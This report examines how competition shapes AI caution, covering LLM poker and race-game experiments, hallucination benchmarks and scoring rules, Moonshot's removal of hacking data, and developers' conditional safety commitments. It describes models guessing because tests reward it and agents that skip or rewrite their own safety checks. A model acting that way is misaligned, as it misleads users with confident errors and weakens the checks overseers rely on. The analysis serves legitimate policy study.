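In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play poker. Each model first played against five copies of itself, and then all six shared a table. Both settings had 30 sessions of 100 hands. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek were the most cautious, entering about a fifth of hands when playing copies of themselves. GPT-5.4 was the boldest and entered about 45%.

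| Model | Hands won against copies of itself | Hands won at the mixed table | Average win at the mixed table (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 8.1% | 163 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 17.0% | 12.1% | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.9% | 12.9% | 125 |
| Xiaomi MiMo V2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 18.7% | 147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.8% | 19.2% | 168 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.2% | 30.8% | 130 |

When everyone at the table is equally cautious, each player wins about a sixth of the hands. At the mixed table, the bold model took many of the hands that the cautious ones gave up.

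GPT-5.4 won more hands, but the results don't show whether it won more chips than Gemini, which risked its chips less often. The figures imply that GPT-5.4 entered about 53 of every 100 hands at the mixed table and lost 23 of them, while Gemini entered 16 and lost 8. Leaving aside the small compulsory bets, each would break even if it lost about 175 chips in an average losing hand.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which players repeatedly choose a safe or an unsafe move. The unsafe move always brings more progress and a higher immediate payoff, but raises the chance that the winner suffers a setback. In the study's theoretical benchmark model, the most common strategy depends on the maximum chance of a setback. At 10%, it is to always play unsafe. At 60%, it is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, it is to start safe and then copy the opponent.

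A market may be unstable even when most of its traders are not prone to causing bubbles. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), six different language models traded in the same simulated market 50 times. Price bubbles sometimes formed even though only a minority of the models tend to create them, apparently because the others adapted to what was happening.

None of these experiments covers shared office work, where a cautious agent could fall behind others. If two agents edit the same document and one waits 20 minutes for approval, the other's changes will probably go in first. The agent that waited may then have to redo its work, and its user may need to approve it again.

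## Competition between AI developers over caution

An AI developer sets much of a model's caution before any user can change a setting, including how readily the model admits ignorance, which dangerous skills it learns and how much testing it gets before release. If less careful rivals win customers, each developer has a reason to reduce these safety margins. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists races between developers among the factors that make every other AI risk worse, because they create pressure to release systems before adequate safety testing.

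In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would lead to a catastrophe (something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years. Assuming practical countermeasures, they put the chance below 10%. These are opinions about the future, so they don't show whether competition has made any model less cautious.

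### Why tests can reward guessing

Many tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is better. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and the model scores higher by saying "I don't know".

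Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to explain why models keep hallucinating, or stating plausible falsehoods. The errors begin when a model learns from a large body of text, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but developers want high test scores, and most tests penalise that answer. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

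Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One always abstains when unsure and the other always guesses, so the second gets 12 more right and 28 wrong:

| Scoring rule | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer costs nothing | 60 | 72 |
| A wrong answer costs 1 point | 60 | 44 |

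Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that one more test for hallucination won't help much while developers compete on the other nine. They propose instructing the model on existing tests to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2 points, but its formula gives 3.

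Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, so they presumably knew how much developers care about rankings. But their argument only shows which behaviour a test rewards, not how strongly developers respond, and the models developers released in 2026 differ a great deal.

### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge on which a model may decline to answer. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. A model with a rate of 59% gave wrong answers to 59% of those questions and declined to answer or answered only in part on the rest. The rate is therefore different from the share of all answers that are wrong.

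| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |

The two Gemini figures come from the test's results page, the Claude figure from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the GPT figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

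The test also has a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Carbon scored 54 and Opus 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus got 65% right and 17% wrong, so Opus would have scored higher if the test had counted only right answers.

This difference affected which model ranked first overall. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. The share of right answers on this test counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. Carbon took first place in October with 59 points to Opus's 58. If the whole 15% had depended on right answers, Opus would have led by about a point.

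Under these weights, guessing no longer raises the score of a model that is 30% sure. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions gets 8.5 index points from the test. If it guessed on the 20 questions it abstained from and got six right, it would get 6.6.

Holding back still adds few points compared with everything else in the index. GPT-6.2 Astra came second overall in November despite its 59% rate. Cutting that rate to 4% without losing any right answers would have added less than three points. The model gained five points over its predecessor, mostly in other ways, so a developer with limited time might reasonably work on something else.

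Even so, competition has not pushed every model towards guessing. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 13. Carbon scored 54 on a harder set of questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The later rise to 59% may partly reflect the change of questions in October.

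### Who pays for a guess or an abstention

When a model declines to answer, the user has to find the answer some other way. When it guesses wrongly, the user may act on the error or pass it on to a client or patient. Little of the extra work or harm falls directly on the developer.

Suppose looking something up costs the user $5 and acting on a wrong answer costs $50. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then costs $35 on average, seven times as much as abstaining. At these costs, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. But suppose the user can spot a wrong answer at once, as when a line of code fails to run. If the failed attempt wastes $2 and the user then looks up the answer for $5, the same guess costs $4.90 on average, slightly less than abstaining.

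A low hallucination rate matters most where nobody checks the answer and an error would harm a third party, such as a patient. The person choosing the model can easily see every refusal to answer but may not notice this benefit.

### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Some precautions directly reduce a model's abilities. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) describes how Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from a model's training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

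The removal lowered the model's score on the test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The model was still good at hacking, so the removal probably limited misuse less than the word "removed" suggests.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weights model, so other people can run it on their own computers. They can switch off any filter Moonshot adds around it, but they can't easily restore knowledge the model never acquired. Leaving material on cyberattacks out of training hurts security staff most, because they would use the model to test their own systems. Much of the benefit goes to possible victims of an attack, who are not Moonshot's customers, just as a full stop at a stop sign protects other road users. A rival that leaves the material in can offer a better tool for security work.

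Moonshot kept its standing among open-weights developers after the change. In October, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weights models, with 46 points. But hacking plays little part in that index, so the ranking mainly shows that the model stayed strong at other things. It would not show whether Moonshot lost customers who wanted a hacking tool.

### An experiment with people in a race

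Test scores measure what developers have produced but don't isolate the effect of a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a game similar to the race between safe and unsafe moves described in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed it. They played in pairs, with each person acting as a company developing a technology.

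In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time as the other. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit of money if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who had moved further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

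Winning also exposed a player to a possible setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each pair played with one of these maximums. For a race of exactly nine rounds, the rules give these average payoffs:

| What the player and the rival do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
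|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player chooses Unsafe once, rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always chooses Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A player who chooses Unsafe just once beats a rival who never does, and adds little risk. When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe end up much worse off than two who always choose Safe, yet neither gains by being the only one to switch to Safe throughout. When the maximum is 10%, both players do slightly better if they always choose Unsafe, so they have no private reason to avoid it.

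Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% conditions, and expected less Unsafe play at the higher risk. They found no difference. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both. Given the payoffs, this may be because getting slightly ahead of a careful rival is almost as profitable at 90% as at 60%. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either.

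The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. In the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, the effect was smaller for players who had just chosen Safe themselves, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

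The claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has weaker support. After both players chose Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

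Applying these results to AI companies requires further assumptions. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. The players risked only a few pounds and had no customers, regulators or reputations to consider, so a real company might be more careful. But a setback in the game hurt only the player who caused it, while a failure at an AI company could hurt many people outside it. The company's own losses would therefore be a weaker restraint. The experiment gives some reason to expect that a developer will copy a rival's shortcuts, but it can't show how often this happens.

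### Selection among agents

Caution could also decline without any developer deciding to reduce it. If agents with fewer checks finish more work, customers may buy more of them and engineers may copy their designs. Suppose 10% of agents skip a certain check, and each month the number of these agents grows 5% faster than the number of others. They would make up half of all agents after about 45 months, even if nobody compared the two designs for safety.

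Agents that skip the check lose their advantage if the resulting accidents lead customers to withdraw an extra 5% of them each month. A customer who loses files will replace the agent, but one whose agent damages a stranger's files may never find out. Selection therefore removes checks that protect outsiders more readily than checks that protect the customer.

Fernández Domingos and Han simulated their race in a population whose members copy successful strategies. Higher risk favoured more careful strategies, as in the benchmark model in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Their model fitted the players' behaviour best when selection was weak and players often changed strategy at random, so the pressure towards one strategy was modest even in the laboratory.

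Competition could plausibly select against cautious agents, but nobody has yet clearly observed this in a market, and the existing evidence is indirect. Many users have switched off permission prompts, which shows demand for fewer interruptions, but changing a setting does not show that one product is driving out another. Models with hallucination rates of 4% and 59% were also available in the same season. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent able to rewrite its own design can also rewrite its safety checks, but the paper analyzes security, not competition between products.

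### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have acknowledged that competition might lead them to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

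The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small.

An AI developer may reason that holding back alone would reduce the risk of a disaster too little to justify giving up the market. That reasoning is sound for one company but risky as a general rule. Suppose four developers each add a 1% yearly chance of a disaster by going ahead without strong safeguards. If one holds back, the total chance falls from 3.9% to 3.0%. But the others can make the same calculation, and if all four go ahead because of it, the total stays at 3.9%. It would be zero if all four held back.

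A conditional promise can also encourage care, because a developer that knows its rivals will respond to any shortcut can't expect to keep the lead it gains. This works only if developers can see what the others are doing. A false report of a rival's shortcut could start a round of retaliation that neither side wanted, so OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts first is important.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment, made in 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

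Critics saw this as giving in to the race that Anthropic had warned about. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) describes a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision.

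If Anthropic had paused alone while its rivals carried on, it would have given up influence for a limited reduction in risk. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and a company that withdraws the promise as competition intensifies makes it harder for rivals to trust the next one. Anthropic's decision to withdraw its promise is the clearest evidence in this section that rivalry weakens caution, because the company gave competition as a reason. However, the decision concerned what Anthropic would do in a future emergency, and it doesn't show that any model on sale became less safe.

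Developers could avoid the problem by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law makes this difficult. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption.

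The subscribers' concern is understandable because rivals that agree to improve their products more slowly can use safety as an excuse for giving customers less. Yet if courts accepted public support for a slowdown as proof of an agreement, executives would have a reason to keep quiet about risks they all face. A rule that binds every competitor, like the one that banned naked access to stock exchanges, would make a private agreement unnecessary.

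### When caution pays

A developer can also gain from being more careful than its rivals. When Google returned to the top three AI developers in September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains to fewer hallucinations and better work as an agent. Argon scored 53 on the then-current version of the index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model in the same class.

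More tests now count careless work as failure. On a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, a document with a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A test of office tasks gives credit only for what an agent completes without breaking its rules. This kind of change, which Kalai and colleagues wanted in mainstream tests, rewards some forms of caution.

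OpenAI evidently expects customers to care about accuracy, since it advertised a hallucination rate when it launched GPT-6 Astra. But Fortune (2026) found that the company changed the figure from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and lowered the previous model's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the published numbers were its best estimates. The 2% figure is far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured, so the two must measure different things. Customers who can't tell which figure matters for their work may choose a well-advertised model over a more careful one.

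These examples show that caution can improve a model's ranking and that developers think caution attracts customers. They don't show how many customers chose a model because it was more careful. Sales would be stronger evidence. Argon's ranking is weak evidence of demand because only selected users had access to it at launch.

The threat of liability gives developers another reason to be careful. A single crash and its aftermath led to the closure of Cruise, the robotaxi company, and an AI developer could also lose more from one serious failure than it gained by releasing a model early. The race experiment offers only weak support for the idea that heavier private losses make people more careful. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, compared with 56% at the higher levels. But the researchers added the 10% condition later, and the groups differed in other ways,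 including nationality: 69% of players in the 10% condition were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. Once the researchers adjusted for such differences, the direct effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant.

Liability also works better for some harms than for others. When an agent deletes a company's files, the company knows what it lost and whom to blame. But if a model gives a million people slightly wrong answers, few of them will notice and hardly any will sue, so the developer needs a reason other than liability to care about those errors.
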